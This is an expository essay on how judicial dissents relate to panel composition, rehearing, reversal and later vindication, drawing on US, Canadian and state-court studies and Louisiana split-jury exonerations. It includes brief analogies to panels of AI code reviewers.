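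*The Interplay of Ideological Diversity, Dissents, and Discretionary Review* (Beim and Kastellec, 2014) examines outcomes and dissents in 1,412 death sentence appeals between 1983 and 2012. The courts assign judges effectively at random, and the lower courts had ruled for prisoners at similar rates whatever kind of panel heard the appeal. Differences in outcome between panels are therefore unlikely to come from differences in the cases. The sample deliberately included every case with a dissent, so Beim and Kastellec weighted the figures to correct for this.

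| Panel | Prisoner wins some relief | Outnumbered judge dissents when the panel grants relief | Outnumbered judge dissents when the panel denies relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Republican appointees | 15% | – | – |
| Two Republican, one Democratic | 22% | 0.7% | 12% |
| Two Democratic, one Republican | 31% | 24% | 0.4% |
| Three Democratic appointees | 51% | – | – |

The Republican appointee dissented in 4 of the 275 cases in which two Democratic appointees denied relief, and the Democratic appointee dissented in 3 of the 136 in which two Republican appointees granted it. Presumably the outnumbered judge had got the preferred result. The majority did not always give way to that judge, since even panels of three Democratic appointees denied relief about half the time.

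The figures allow a rough comparison between how many outcomes a judge changes and how often that judge openly dissents. Of 100 cases heard by two Democratic appointees and one Republican, about 31 end in relief, and the Republican dissents in about 7 of those. If a third Democratic appointee replaced the Republican, about 51 would end in relief. The Republican's presence prevents about 20 grants of relief, nearly three times the number of open dissents. Adjusting for differences between circuits and years lowers the estimate to about 16.

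Some of those 20 outcomes change without any judge giving way, because two Democratic appointees can disagree with each other and leave the third judge to decide. The effect may also be specific to death-penalty cases, where the law is fairly settled and the parties' appointees are far apart. Beim and Kastellec make no claim about other cases. Sunstein and colleagues had earlier found no panel effect in a smaller set of capital cases.

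### Why a majority gives way

Dissent aversion easily explains why an outnumbered judge goes along with the other two, but it less easily explains why those two would moderate their positions. The legal scholar Richard Revesz, whom Kim quotes, argued that if judges only wanted to avoid writing dissents, the outnumbered judge alone would moderate.

Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller proposed in 1998 that the outnumbered judge can act as a whistleblower. A majority that wants to stretch the law knows that a dissent could expose it to the full circuit or the Supreme Court, so it stays closer to precedent. Two judges of the D.C. Circuit rejected this account. Patricia Wald wrote that threats of dissent were not very effective in changing a panel's course, and Harry Edwards called the hypothesis "absurd". In Edwards's view, judges on mixed panels moderate because they listen to and persuade one another.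 Sunstein and colleagues suggest conformity as the explanation. Conformity could account for an outnumbered judge's silence, but it explains less well why the majority would yield.

Epstein and colleagues combine dissent aversion with differences in how strongly judges feel about a case. Suppose one judge cares strongly, and the other two lean the opposite way without caring much. The first judge would be willing to write a dissent, which would take up the others' time and reduce goodwill among them. One of the two may decide that the case isn't worth the trouble and switch sides, perhaps hoping for the same courtesy later. The remaining judge would then have to dissent alone, and so is likely to follow. This answers Revesz's objection, because judges in the majority also want to avoid a dissent, even one written by someone else.

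Kim devised a test to distinguish fear of review from influences within the panel. If judges fear reversal, a majority should yield more often when the reviewing court is likely to side with the outnumbered judge. If only discussion or conformity affects votes, the reviewing court's leanings should make no difference. In the sex-discrimination cases, the Supreme Court's leanings made no difference, but the circuit's did. When the outnumbered judge was closer to the circuit's overall leanings than the majority was, the majority judges voted along party lines less often and the outnumbered judge did so more often.

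This is good evidence against explanations that consider only the three judges on the panel. It does not prove that majorities fear reversal, since full circuits so rarely rehear a case. Beim and Kastellec point out that a judge with precedent on their side has better arguments as well as a more credible threat, so persuasion could produce the same pattern. Strength of feeling could also explain it, if judges are more willing to dissent when they expect the rest of the circuit to agree with them.

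Epstein and colleagues doubt that persuasion has much effect, because liberal and conservative judges rarely argue from shared premises. This objection is weaker when a case depends on something in the record or a precedent that two judges overlooked. Their own explanation also has a gap, because they did not measure how strongly each judge felt about a case.

The explanations differ on how seriously to take a published dissent. Epstein and colleagues reason that a judge whose objection could embarrass the majority would usually win it over before publication. Published dissents would then tend to lack a damaging objection, which might be why later courts so rarely cite them. Beim and Kastellec argue that dissents are informative because they are rare. Judges save them for the decisions they most object to, so a dissent can help the full circuit find decisions worth rehearing.

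Discussion could keep some of the strongest objections from becoming dissents, while the effort of writing a dissent filters out the weakest. In an AI panel that debates before voting, a persuasive objection might likewise change how the other models vote and so never appear as a dissent. But nothing comparable to a judge's effort of writing would keep a model from raising trivial objections.

### What a unanimous vote can hide

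When three judges vote unanimously to uphold a death sentence, one or even two of them may have wanted to grant relief but given way to the rest. If two did, the result is the opposite of what the judges would have reached by voting their own views. Judges can also agree on a narrower ruling or milder wording to prevent a dissent, which changes the opinion but leaves the vote unanimous. A court's dissent rate is therefore a minimum estimate of how often its judges disagree.

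Supreme Court justices take an initial vote in conference, which gives researchers a rare chance to compare votes before and after negotiation. Forrest Maltzman and Paul Wahlbeck, whose study Epstein and colleagues cite, compared those votes with the published ones for the 1969–1985 terms. Although open dissent is routine on the Court, at least one justice had switched in 36.6% of cases, generally to join the majority. Justice Byron White moved to the majority in 22.5% of the cases where he had started in the minority, but left it in only 3.3% of those where he had started in the majority.

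Even judges who sincerely vote the same way may agree only on the result. Truscott and Feldman, in *Download the SCOTUSblog Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term*, count 42% of that term's decisions as unanimous. For the following term, Supreme Court Report lists 23 unanimous decisions out of 57, but in seven of them the justices agreed on the judgment but did not all join one opinion explaining it.

Panel effects also distort the records of individual judges. Suppose that, in the model, a Democratic appointee who would choose the conservative outcome 30% of the time when voting freely sits on a court with one other Democratic appointee and ten Republican ones. A Republican appointee who would choose it 70% of the time sits on a court with two other Republican appointees and nine Democratic ones. If both dissent in a quarter of their disagreements, the Democratic appointee votes conservatively 54.5%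 of the time and the Republican appointee 50.3%, so their votes make the Democratic appointee look like the more conservative of the two.

The same could happen to a team that measured its AI reviewers' catch rates from votes cast after a discussion, since each reviewer's rate would partly depend on the other models on the panel.

Changes in a dissent rate are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Much of the fall at the Federal Circuit followed the departure of Judge Pauline Newman, whom *Expertise, Ideology, and Dissent* also describes as an exceptionally frequent dissenter. The court's judicial council suspended her from new cases in 2023 after a dispute about her fitness, which continues. But her own votes can't explain the whole change. Crouch found that panels without her had a dissent in over 12% of cases while she was on the court. After she left, the court's rate fell to about 6%.

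Crouch suggests several possible reasons. Newman's example may have encouraged colleagues to dissent, or the judges who suspended her may now want to present a united front. Newer judges may also share more common ground, and the most disputed questions of patent law may have settled. The judges may therefore agree more than they used to, or they may still disagree but hold back. If they are holding back, lawyers and higher courts have lost one of the few ways to find out about the disagreement.

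## Which dissents lead higher courts to review and reverse

When a judge on a three-judge federal appeals panel dissents, the full court becomes much more likely to rehear the case, but it still leaves most such decisions alone. It has to work out which dissents point to a serious problem without examining every case itself. By law, some other courts can't choose which dissents to review. In Canadian criminal cases, for example, the losing side has a right to appeal on any question of law on which an appeals judge dissented.

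### Why a rare dissent is informative

In *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy*, Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec treat a dissenting judge as a whistleblower, someone inside an organisation who reports colleagues to those above them. The players in their model are the full court, the two judges in the panel's majority, and the third judge, who may dissent.

Suppose the case is about whether a police search was legal, and every search has a rating from 0 to 100 for how intrusive it was. The full court would strike down only searches rated above 80. The majority is more liberal and would like to strike down all of them. Events then run as follows:

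1. The majority, which knows the facts, upholds the search or strikes it down.
2. The third judge, who also knows the facts, decides whether to dissent. Dissenting has a cost, such as the effort of writing.
3. The full court sees the ruling and any dissent, but not the facts. It decides whether to rehear the case, which takes time it could spend on others.
4. If it rehears the case, it learns the facts and makes the final decision. A reversal damages the majority's reputation.

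When a majority more liberal than the full court upholds a search, the full court has no reason to review the ruling, because it would accept any search that such a majority accepts. Only that majority's rulings against a search are suspect. When the majority is more conservative than the full court, the suspect rulings are those that uphold a search.

The third judge wants only to get rulings reversed, and a rehearing always brings out the facts. Dissenting from a ruling that the full court would uphold would be wasted effort, so the third judge never does it. In the model, then, every dissent is justified, and the full court is unsure only about how far the majority departed from its wishes. It minds much more about a majority that struck down a search rated 40 than one that struck down a search rated 75. After a dissent, its expected gain from a rehearing is

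80 − (average rating of the searches over which this judge would dissent)

Suppose the majority strikes down every search rated above 40, and cases are spread evenly along the scale. If a judge dissents only when the rating is below 50, the disputed cases average 45, so the expected gain is 35. If a judge dissents from every departure, the disputed cases run from 40 to 80 and average 60, so the expected gain is only 20. If the cost of a rehearing is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the full court rehears 35% of the cases where the selective judge dissents and 20% of those where the frequent dissenter does.

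Judges' own leanings affect how selectively they dissent. A very conservative judge disagrees with most liberal rulings, while a moderately liberal one objects only to the extreme ones. An objection from the majority's usual ally, which Beim and colleagues call a counter-preference signal, is therefore stronger evidence of a serious departure than one from a habitual opponent. But if a very conservative judge joins a liberal ruling, the full court can be fairly confident that the ruling is acceptable. In the example, the full court would never rehear a case in which the frequent dissenter stayed silent, but it would rehear 9% of those in which the selective judge stayed silent.

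Automated reviewers show a similar pattern, but for a different reason. In Shu's comparison, a flag from the lenient GLM was much stronger evidence of a defect than one from the strict Doubao, because so many of Doubao's flags were false alarms, which the whistleblower model rules out. Rarity alone doesn't make an objection credible, since a reviewer that flagged one item in fifty at random would provide no information.

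### When more dissent makes a panel less obedient

The majority anticipates all this. If it strikes down a search that the full court would uphold, it gets its way unless the full court rehears the case. Let *q* be the chance of a rehearing and *c* the cost to the majority of being reversed. A majority that would like to strike down every search takes the risk only when the search's rating is above

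c × q / (1 − q)

The more likely a rehearing, the more searches the majority upholds against its own wishes. Beim and colleagues give a numerical example in which *c* is equivalent to 80 on this scale. Solving their equations for three kinds of third judge gives these results:

| Third judge | Chance of a rehearing after a dissent | Majority upholds searches rated below |
|---|---|---|
| Never dissents | – | 22 |
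| Dissents only below 44 | 36% | 44 |
| Dissents from every departure | 26% | 28 |

The selective judge has twice as much influence as no dissenter at all, because the majority upholds every search that judge would otherwise dissent over. The selective judge therefore never writes a dissent. The judge who objects to every departure has much less influence. This judge's extra dissents concern milder departures, so the full court responds less often to any of this judge's dissents, and the majority takes more risks.

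Even a judge who shared the full court's preferences and bore its burdens would dissent too often. The majority has already ruled when the judge decides whether to dissent, so the judge considers only the current case and not the effect on later threats to dissent. Judges know this danger, and Beim and colleagues quote Ruth Bader Ginsburg's warning about "crying wolf too often".

The model also implies that dissents appear only when judges are so ready to dissent that their threats to do so have become less effective. This seems unrealistic, since judges on real courts also dissent to state their views or because they misjudge what the full court wants. The model assumes, too, that the law is clear and that everyone knows the full court's preferences.

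### Testing the theory on U.S. appeals

In their 2016 test, Beim and colleagues used 5,589 published panel decisions from 1986 to 2002. Full courts had voted to rehear 792 of them, which were nearly all the panel decisions reheard in that period. The rest were a sample of decisions that full courts had not reheard. Because full courts rehear only about 1% of published decisions, Beim and colleagues weighted the data to match that proportion.

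They scored each judge's ideology from the politics of the president who appointed the judge, or of home-state senators in the president's party, so the scores did not depend on the votes under study. They then identified the judge on each panel most likely to be a whistleblower. This was the most conservative judge if the panel's middle judge was more liberal than the full court's, and the most liberal judge if the panel's middle judge was more conservative. They counted a liberal decision as suspect if the panel was more liberal than the full court, and likewise a conservative decision if the panel was more conservative.

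The table gives the estimated chance that the full court would rehear a suspect decision.

| | Unanimous | Likeliest whistleblower dissents |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower closest to the majority | 0.9% | 17% |
| Whistleblower farthest from the majority | Under 0.9% | 3% |
| Panel farthest from the full court | 5% | 51% |
| Panel farther than three-quarters of panels | 0.7% | 11% |
| Panel closest to the full court | 0.3% | 4% |

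Both main predictions about rehearings held. An ally's dissent was more than five times as likely to lead to a rehearing as an opponent's, and the uncertainty ranges (10% to 26% for allies, 1% to 5% for opponents) do not overlap. A dissent also added more to the chance of a rehearing when the panel was far from the full court. But the 51% figure is for the most extreme panels, and its uncertainty range is 28% to 71%.

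A dissent multiplies the odds of a rehearing by about 20 for the most distant panels, 17 for those in the fourth row and 14 for the closest. Most of the growth in the effect in percentage points therefore comes from the higher rate at which distant panels are reheard even without a dissent. A court would produce nearly the same figures if it gave every dissent much the same weight and was also more suspicious of distant panels.

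The result for allies is harder to attribute to other causes. When the decision was not suspect, a dissent still made a rehearing more likely, but the dissenter's closeness to the majority made no difference, as the theory predicts. Courts assign judges to panels at random, so Beim and colleagues argue that hidden differences between cases are unlikely to explain why some dissenters have more influence.

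Random assignment doesn't show how that influence works. In the model, the full court can't see the facts and has to infer them from who dissented. Real judges can read the panel's opinion, the dissent and the losing party's petition. If allies dissent only from the worst rulings, a full court that read these documents would rehear more of the cases in which an ally dissented, even if it ignored who the dissenter was. Either way, an ally's dissent helps predict which cases a full court will want to rehear.

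A dissent by a judge other than the most likely whistleblower multiplied the odds of a rehearing by about 12, so full courts do not listen only to dissenters who fit the theory. The odds were also about twice as high when the panel had overturned the trial court or agency. A reversal means the panel's majority disagreed with the decision-maker below, even if all three panel judges agreed.

### Which decisions the full court reversed

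Full courts decided 772 of the reheard cases and reversed the panel in 68% of those. They were more likely to reverse a suspect decision if it had drawn a whistleblowing dissent than if it was unanimous, whatever the judges' positions. This difference was statistically clear across most of the range of positions.

For unanimous decisions, the distance between the panel and the full court had a large effect on the chance of reversal. The estimated chance was 82% for the most distant panels and 56% for panels whose middle judge had the same score as the full court's middle judge.

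Several predictions failed:

- According to the theory, a full court that rehears a case after a whistleblowing dissent always reverses. In fact it often upheld the panel, especially when the dissenter was far from the majority or the panel was close to the full court.
- Full courts should never rehear decisions that are not suspect, and whistleblowers should never dissent from them. Both happened, and these decisions made up about a third of the rehearings.
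- Among reheard unanimous decisions, reversal should be less likely when the silent judge is far from the majority. The estimate pointed that way, but there was a 30% probability that the true relationship was flat or ran in the opposite direction.

As predicted, full courts were less likely to rehear a unanimous decision if the silent judge was far from the majority. But for the average panel the chance of rehearing was below 1% either way, so the difference had little practical effect.

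The first failure matters most for anyone using dissents to find errors. The theory assumes dissenters are always right about what the full court would do, but real dissenters are sometimes wrong. Still, the most successful dissents came from judges close to the majority, on panels far from the full court. The dissenter's position therefore helps predict both whether an objection will get a hearing and whether it will succeed.

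### Courts where a dissent guarantees an appeal

If a court of appeal upholds a person's conviction, the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) gives them the right to appeal to the Supreme Court of Canada on any question of law on which an appeal judge dissented. They need the Supreme Court's permission, known as leave, to appeal on other questions of law. A person whose acquittal the court of appeal sets aside has the same right, and doesn't need a dissent if that court enters a guilty verdict itself. Section 693, in the version listed as current to 26 May 2026, gives a matching right to prosecutors who lose in the court of appeal.

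The courts read this trigger narrowly. In *R. v. Hazout* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada threw out an appeal because the dissent was not on a question of law alone and the defendant had not asked for leave. Law Times' *Dissent within meaning of s. 691(1)(a) of Criminal Code* describes a case in which one judge thought the police had violated the accused's rights when they obtained a DNA sample. That judge voted with the majority and would have admitted the evidence anyway, so the disagreement did not count as a dissent.

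New York sets a higher threshold in civil cases. Until 1985, a single dissent in the Appellate Division, the state's intermediate court, could allow an appeal to its highest court, the Court of Appeals. The current rule, as given in Counsel Stack's *Appeals to the court of appeals as of right* (2026), requires at least two justices to dissent on a question of law in favour of the appealing party. The Appellate Division usually sits in panels of four or five, so the rule works like a minority veto, except that the dissenters secure a further hearing instead of deciding the case.

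Few New York appeals now take this route. Newman and Ahmuty (2025), in *Dissent-Based Appeals as of Right to the Court Of Appeals*, count 5 among the 75 civil appeals decided in 2024. The court upheld the decision in 3 of them and reversed it in 2. In 2025 there were 14 among 79, according to Mondaq's *2025 Annual Report of Clerk of the Court of Appeals*. The five outcomes from 2024 are too few to show whether two dissents predict reversal better than one.

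Under Louisiana's constitution, if two judges on a three-judge appeals panel want to change or overturn a trial court's judgment in a civil case and the third dissents, the case must be argued again before at least five judges prior to a decision. At that point, two judges are on one side, and the dissenter and the trial judge are on the other. The rule doesn't apply when the majority would uphold the judgment.

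### North Carolina's repeal

In North Carolina, a single dissent in the Court of Appeals used to give a right of appeal to the state's Supreme Court. The legislature abolished this right in its 2023 budget act for appellate cases filed on or after 3 October of that year. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *Appeals of right from certain decisions of the Court of Appeals*, the main remaining right of appeal is for cases that directly involve a substantial constitutional question. In December 2025 the Supreme Court held that a dissent still triggered an appeal of right in a case already pending before the repeal, according to an update to Leerberg's *Did the NC Supreme Court Just Extend the Dissent-Based Appeal Period* (2025).

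The best-documented arguments about the change come from Bob Edmunds, a practising lawyer, rather than the legislature. In Fox Rothschild's *Will Appeals of Right Be Left* (2023), written while the bill was pending, Edmunds points out that dissents vary in quality. In many of these appeals, all the justices agreed that either the majority or the dissent was unquestionably correct, but only after the lawyers had prepared and argued the case again and the justices had studied the record. Under a petition system, the justices can screen out such cases with little work. But a Court of Appeals judge loses the power to compel a hearing, and lawyers lose some of their chances to argue before the Supreme Court.

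The repeal also offers a rough test of why judges dissent. If they dissent to bring about review, they should do so less once a dissent no longer guarantees it. Leerberg (2025), in *Are North Carolina Court of Appeals Judges Dissenting Less*, plotted a six-month rolling average of the share of opinions with a dissent and found that it had, if anything, risen slightly. Leerberg suggests that judges may need more time to change their habits, or that they dissent over important disagreements and never did so mainly to trigger an appeal.

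This is weak evidence against the idea that judges dissent only to get a ruling reversed. Many recent opinions still came from older cases. Of the 30 that the court released on 16 July 2025, 11 appeared to fall under the old rule. A drop in dissents aimed at reversal could also have been offset by a rise in dissents over minor objections. Judges may have kept quiet about these when a dissent would have forced a Supreme Court hearing, and may now feel free to record them.

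In the whistleblower model, having every dissent automatically trigger review would work almost perfectly. A majority that knew a dissent would certainly lead to review, and therefore to reversal, would never make a ruling that it expected to draw one. Real majorities do make such rulings, and the higher court often agrees with them. Automatic review prevents the higher court from screening out weak dissents, so its value depends on how many dissents are weak.

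### How appeals with a dissent fare in Canada

Canada has the best figures on this because its Supreme Court must hear some appeals and chooses which others to hear. Lenczner Slaght's *Factors Influencing the Likelihood of Winning an Appeal at the Supreme* (2022) covers 659 appeals decided from 2012 to 2021. The appellant won at least in part in about 45% of them.

| Feature of the case | Success with this feature | Success otherwise |
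|---|---|---|
| Dissent in the court of appeal | 51% | 42% |
| Court of appeal had allowed the earlier appeal | 54% | 36% |
| Appeal heard as of right, not by leave | 40% | 47% |

Lenczner Slaght, a law firm, reports that all three differences remained statistically significant after controlling for other features of the cases. The gap for dissents is modest, however. The overall success rate implies that roughly a third of the appeals had a dissent in the court below, and with groups of that size the true gap could plausibly be from about 1 to 17 points. Disagreement between the trial court and the court of appeal was associated with twice as large a gap as dissents were. In the U.S. data, too, that kind of disagreement made a rehearing more likely.

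Appeals with a dissent succeed more often, yet appeals as of right, many of which depend on a dissent, succeed less often. Screening probably explains this. When the Supreme Court grants leave, it can favour cases in which it already suspects a mistake, and a dissent may help it see one. When an appeal comes as of right, the court has to hear it whether the dissent is weak or strong. If as-of-right appeals with a dissent succeeded about 40% of the time, like as-of-right appeals in general, then appeals with a dissent that the court chose to hear must have succeeded more than 51% of the time. Lenczner Slaght does not break the results down by both dissent and type of appeal, so the size of that difference is unknown.

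The type of case may also contribute. Appeals under the *Criminal Code* provisions are all criminal. Private disputes need leave to appeal, and those appeals succeeded 57% of the time.

The Supreme Court of Canada allowed 75 of the 185 appeals it decided from 2022 to 2025, or 41%, according to the yearly counts in its *Statistical summary 2016 to 2025* (2026). The summary does not separate outcomes by route or by whether there was a dissent in the lower court, so it can't show whether the earlier gaps have lasted.

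From 2016 to 2025, the Supreme Court of Canada heard 184 automatic appeals, known as appeals as of right. These made up a third of all the appeals it heard, while it granted only 6% to 10% of applications for leave each year. Veel (2026), in *Appeals to the Supreme Court of Canada*, argues that the share of automatic appeals matters more as the court hears fewer appeals overall, because it has less room to choose the cases most important for the development of the law. Schmitz (2026), in *SCC's new session precedes big moves*, reports that eight of the 14 appeals scheduled for the spring 2026 session were as of right.

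### What a reversal rate leaves out

A reversal rate describes only the cases that a higher court examined. Suppose panels issue 100 decisions with a dissent, and the full court rehears 11 and reverses 8, for a reversal rate of 73%. If the full court had reheard all 100, it might have reversed as few as 8 or as many as 97. The observed rate depends on both how good the dissents were and how well the full court chose among them.

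Selection also distorts comparisons between split and unanimous decisions. A full court that rehears very few unanimous decisions will pick those that look wrong for some reason other than a dissent. It may then reverse most of them, as the U.S. full courts did, even if the typical unanimous decision is sound. The gap in reversal rates between split and unanimous decisions can therefore be much smaller than it would be if the court reviewed every case.

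The Canadian as-of-right appeals are closer to an unfiltered sample because the Supreme Court cannot turn them away for lack of merit. But the losing side still decides whether to appeal, and may not do so if its case is hopeless. *Appealing Outcomes* (Lubetsky and Krane, 2009) therefore breaks down the rate at which the Supreme Court overturns lower courts into how often parties appeal, how often the court considers their appeals and how often it allows them.

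Even a complete set of reversals would miss some errors. In the whistleblower model, a ruling is non-compliant if and only if the full court would have preferred a different result. The 2016 test also looked only at results. Beim and colleagues counted a reversal when a panel had reached a liberal result and the full court a conservative one, or vice versa. If the full court found a serious legal mistake but reached a result that leaned the same way, they counted the case as upheld.

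The pattern of reversals also suggests that judges' preferences played a large part. Technical mistakes alone would not obviously explain why unanimous rulings by distant panels were so much more likely to be reversed than those by close ones. Beim and Kastellec earlier found that conservative full courts were more likely to rehear liberal decisions with a dissent than conservative ones, while liberal full courts did the opposite. In the Ninth Circuit, where the chief judge and ten others drawn by lot rehear a case on behalf of the full court, the same panel ruling could be upheld or reversed depending on which judges were drawn.

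A team that sends split votes to a stronger model faces a similar problem. If the stronger model is stricter about style or untested edge cases, it will uphold objections from dissenters that are equally strict about them, and the team may record those objections as real defects. The record is more reliable if a failing test or other outside evidence confirms each defect.

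## How often dissenters are later proved right

When a higher court reverses a split decision, the dissenter usually learns the result within a few years. Other dissenters wait decades to be vindicated. A later court may adopt their view of the law in a different case, or new facts may show that the majority made a mistake. Only new facts are clear evidence of a hidden error, because a later court may simply have judges with different values.

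The engineer's team could see the lone reviewer proved right in either way. The team might change its coding standard next year so that the reviewer's objection would count as a defect, which would mean it had adopted the reviewer's view of good code. Or the login service might let someone in without a password, showing that the reviewer was right about the code itself.

### Dissents that became law

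In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Louisiana law that required separate railway carriages for Black and white passengers. Justice John Marshall Harlan, the only dissenter, argued that the Constitution did not let a state sort its citizens by race. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Court unanimously ruled against segregated public schools, and Harlan's dissent is now widely admired.

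The justices who ruled against school segregation in 1954 had no new facts about Homer Plessy's train journey, but they read the same constitutional guarantee differently. Nearly everyone now agrees that Harlan was right to dissent in Plessy's case, for moral and legal reasons that would hold even if the Court had never changed its mind. The reversal itself is weaker evidence that he was right. In 2022 the Court overruled *Roe v. Wade*, which had guaranteed a right to abortion for almost fifty years. Formally, that vindicated the two justices who had dissented in 1973, but Americans still disagree about which decision was the mistake.

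Later courts can also undo a vindication. *On the Evolution of the Canonical Dissent* (Krishnakumar, 2000) describes how Justice Stephen Field dissented in the 1870s from rulings that let states create a monopoly and regulate prices. By the early twentieth century, the Court had largely adopted Field's view that the Constitution protects economic liberty. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), it struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, and after 1937 the Court adopted his view instead of Field's.

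### How often the Court overrules itself

Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* (2026) counts 29,202 Supreme Court rulings through the 2024 term, of which 236 (0.8%) overturned an earlier ruling. In the 20 most recent terms, 21 of 1,471 did (1.4%). Some rulings overturned several precedents, and the breakdown by age adds up to 292 overturned decisions, about 1% of all the Court's rulings. The count includes a decision only if a majority of the justices explicitly overruled it or used equivalent language.

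The overturned decisions had stood for about 29 years on average, and ten of them had stood for at least a century, so most dissents of the past two decades are too recent to judge.

Benjamin and Desmarais, in *Standing the Test of Time* (2012), followed 7,181 Supreme Court decisions from the 1953–2008 terms and found that the Court had overruled about 3% of them by 2008. Their rate is higher than Pew's partly because the Court overruled itself much less often in the nineteenth century. In nearly the same years, about 62% of the Court's decisions drew a dissent. Even if every overruled decision had drawn a dissent, the Court would have overruled fewer than 5% of the decisions with dissents by 2008.

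That limit covers only complete victories. Epstein, Landes and Liptak (2015), in *The Decision to Depart (or Not) from Constitutional Precedent*, studied 558 instances from the 2005–2013 terms in which a brief attacked a precedent or defended one against attack. The Court formally overruled the precedent in 22 of them, or 4%. It overruled, criticised, limited or otherwise weakened the precedent in about 28%. These figures do not show how often the Court was following an old dissent when it overruled or weakened a precedent.

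*When Dissents Matter* (Corley, Steigerwalt and Ward, 2023) traces the influence of past dissents on later majority opinions. It finds that majorities respond to dissents that threaten their own opinions, and that careful arguments can persuade them. This helps explain which dissents have influence, but not how often dissents succeed. A dissent can also have influence without being right. *Intracourt dialogue* (Corley and Ward, 2020) found that majority opinions were more likely to discuss a dissent if it cited many precedents or came from an ideologically mixed group of justices, but also if it had a negative emotional tone or used adverbs.

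### Narrow and one-sided majorities

If dissents reveal weak decisions, later courts should overrule narrow decisions more often than unanimous ones. Benjamin and Desmarais tested this using how many justices joined the majority opinion and how far apart ideologically the most liberal and most conservative of those justices were. They did not count a justice who agreed with the result but did not join the opinion as part of the majority.

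The regression estimates imply that each additional justice who joins an opinion makes it about 19% less likely to be overruled. An opinion that eight justices joined is about 1.2 times as likely to be overruled as one that all nine joined, and an opinion with a bare majority of five is about 2.3 times as likely. Among opinions with majorities of the same size, those joined by ideologically broad groups were 50% to 70% less likely to be overruled than those joined by narrow ones. The estimate for breadth is less certain because it is statistically significant at the usual level only on a one-sided test.

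A factor of 1.2 would raise a 3% chance of overruling to 3.6%. So a lone dissent on the Supreme Court barely helps predict whether the Court will later overrule the decision.

The reason for the pattern is also unclear. Justices may recognise weak reasoning and refuse to join it, in which case a dissent points to a flaw. Later judges may also treat the vote itself as a sign of quality, or the author may have softened the opinion to win extra votes, leaving later courts less to object to. Benjamin and Desmarais could not separate these explanations.

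In the study of 558 challenged precedents, neither a unanimous vote nor a one-vote margin clearly predicted whether the Court would depart from a precedent, but criticism by other courts did. The estimated chance that the Court would depart from an otherwise typical precedent was 22% if no court had treated it negatively in the previous year, and 90% if 89% of the courts that discussed it had done so. The study included only 22 overrulings, so it could have missed a moderate effect of the original vote. Lawyers may also attack narrow decisions even when their arguments are weak, which would hide a real difference. Still, many courts had tried to apply these precedents by the time they were challenged, and that experience was more informative than the original vote.

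### Why famous dissents mislead

The New Jersey State Bar Foundation (2025) quotes Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's remark that the United States has a tradition of "dissents becoming the law of the land". But survivorship bias makes lone dissenters seem to be proved right much more often than they are. People remember the dissents of Harlan and Holmes largely because the Court later adopted them, and they forget the thousands that came to nothing.

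Few dissents become famous. Krishnakumar counts a dissent as canonical if later Supreme Court opinions have cited it favourably at least ten times. By 1999, Holmes's dissent in *Lochner* had more than 20 citations and Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in a 1928 wiretapping case had 37, but few others had more than three or four.

Some vindicated dissents are obscure too. In 1895 Harlan dissented when the Court struck down a federal income tax. The Sixteenth Amendment later allowed such a tax, but his dissent never became famous. Justice Samuel Miller dissented when the Court ruled that Congress could not make paper money legal tender. Within about a year the Court overruled itself with an argument like Miller's, but it did not mention his dissent. Krishnakumar suggests that the justices were embarrassed by such a quick reversal and preferred to play it down.

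Famous cases are therefore a poor measure of how often dissenters are right. An engineering team can make the same mistake if it retells the story of a warning that only one reviewer raised and that prevented an outage, but doesn't count the false alarms.

### Louisiana's split juries

When jurors in a criminal trial disagree, new evidence sometimes shows who was right. For more than a century, Louisiana let juries convict people of serious crimes without a unanimous vote. Its 1898 constitution required only nine of twelve votes, so that white jurors could outvote the few Black ones, and a 1970s amendment raised the number to ten. According to WHYY's *The Supreme Court outlawed split juries, but hundreds remain in prison anyway*, Louisiana voters ended the practice for cases from 2019 on, and the Supreme Court ruled it unconstitutional in 2020.

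In its February 2022 *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae*, Innocence Project New Orleans, a law office that represents prisoners with innocence claims, examined 70 Louisiana convictions that had ended in exoneration. The law allowed a split verdict in 39 of them. The other 31 were capital cases, which required unanimity, or cases without a twelve-person jury. At least 20 of the 39 convictions (51%) came from split juries, meaning that one or more jurors had voted to acquit someone who was later exonerated.

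However, split verdicts were common among convictions overall. An analysis by *The Advocate*, a Louisiana newspaper, found at least one holdout (a juror who voted against conviction) in 40% of the state's trial convictions. The share among known wrongful convictions was 51%, only about 1.3 times as high. If most convictions are sound, then about 40% of sound convictions also had a holdout, and 1.3 is close to the likelihood ratio of a split verdict.

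If 4% of convictions are wrongful, these figures imply that about 5.1% of split convictions are wrongful, compared with 3.2% of unanimous ones. A lawyer who could reinvestigate only some cases would do slightly better by starting with the split ones. But about 19 in 20 of those would be sound, and nearly half of all wrongful convictions would be unanimous. So although holdouts were often right when the majority was wrong, a split verdict was only weak evidence that a conviction was wrongful.

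With only 39 cases, the true share of split verdicts among such exonerations could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 66%, which would put the ratio between 0.9 and 1.7. That range includes 1, so the data are compatible with no connection.

How the cases came to light could also push the ratio up or down. Innocence Project New Orleans wrote its brief to persuade Louisiana's highest court to reopen old split verdicts, and it had represented the prisoner in 38 of the 70 cases. If lawyers prefer clients with split verdicts, such cases will be overrepresented among exonerations. But some of the 19 verdicts not counted as split may have been. In one trial, the judge collected the jurors' written votes, declared the verdict legal and left the votes out of the record. If five of the 19 were split, the ratio would rise to 1.6.

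The 51% and the 40% also cover different groups of trials, possibly from different periods and under different voting rules. The defendants differed too. The newspaper found holdouts in 43% of convictions of Black defendants and 33% of convictions of white defendants. Most of the people exonerated after a split verdict were Black, so 43% may be the fairer comparison, which would lower the ratio to 1.2.

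The list of exonerations also leaves out undiscovered wrongful convictions. In 1999 a Louisiana jury voted ten to two to convict Jill Miller of murdering her husband. The foreman later swore that the jurors would not have convicted her of that charge if they had known about several pieces of evidence, some of which supported her claim of self-defence. She was still in prison in 2023, and no court has settled whether the two holdouts were right.

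Even an exoneration does not prove that a holdout had spotted the error. The registry behind the 70 cases generally requires evidence of innocence that the trial jury did not see. The holdouts may have noticed weaknesses in the prosecution's case, or they may have been reluctant to convict anyone and happened to be right.

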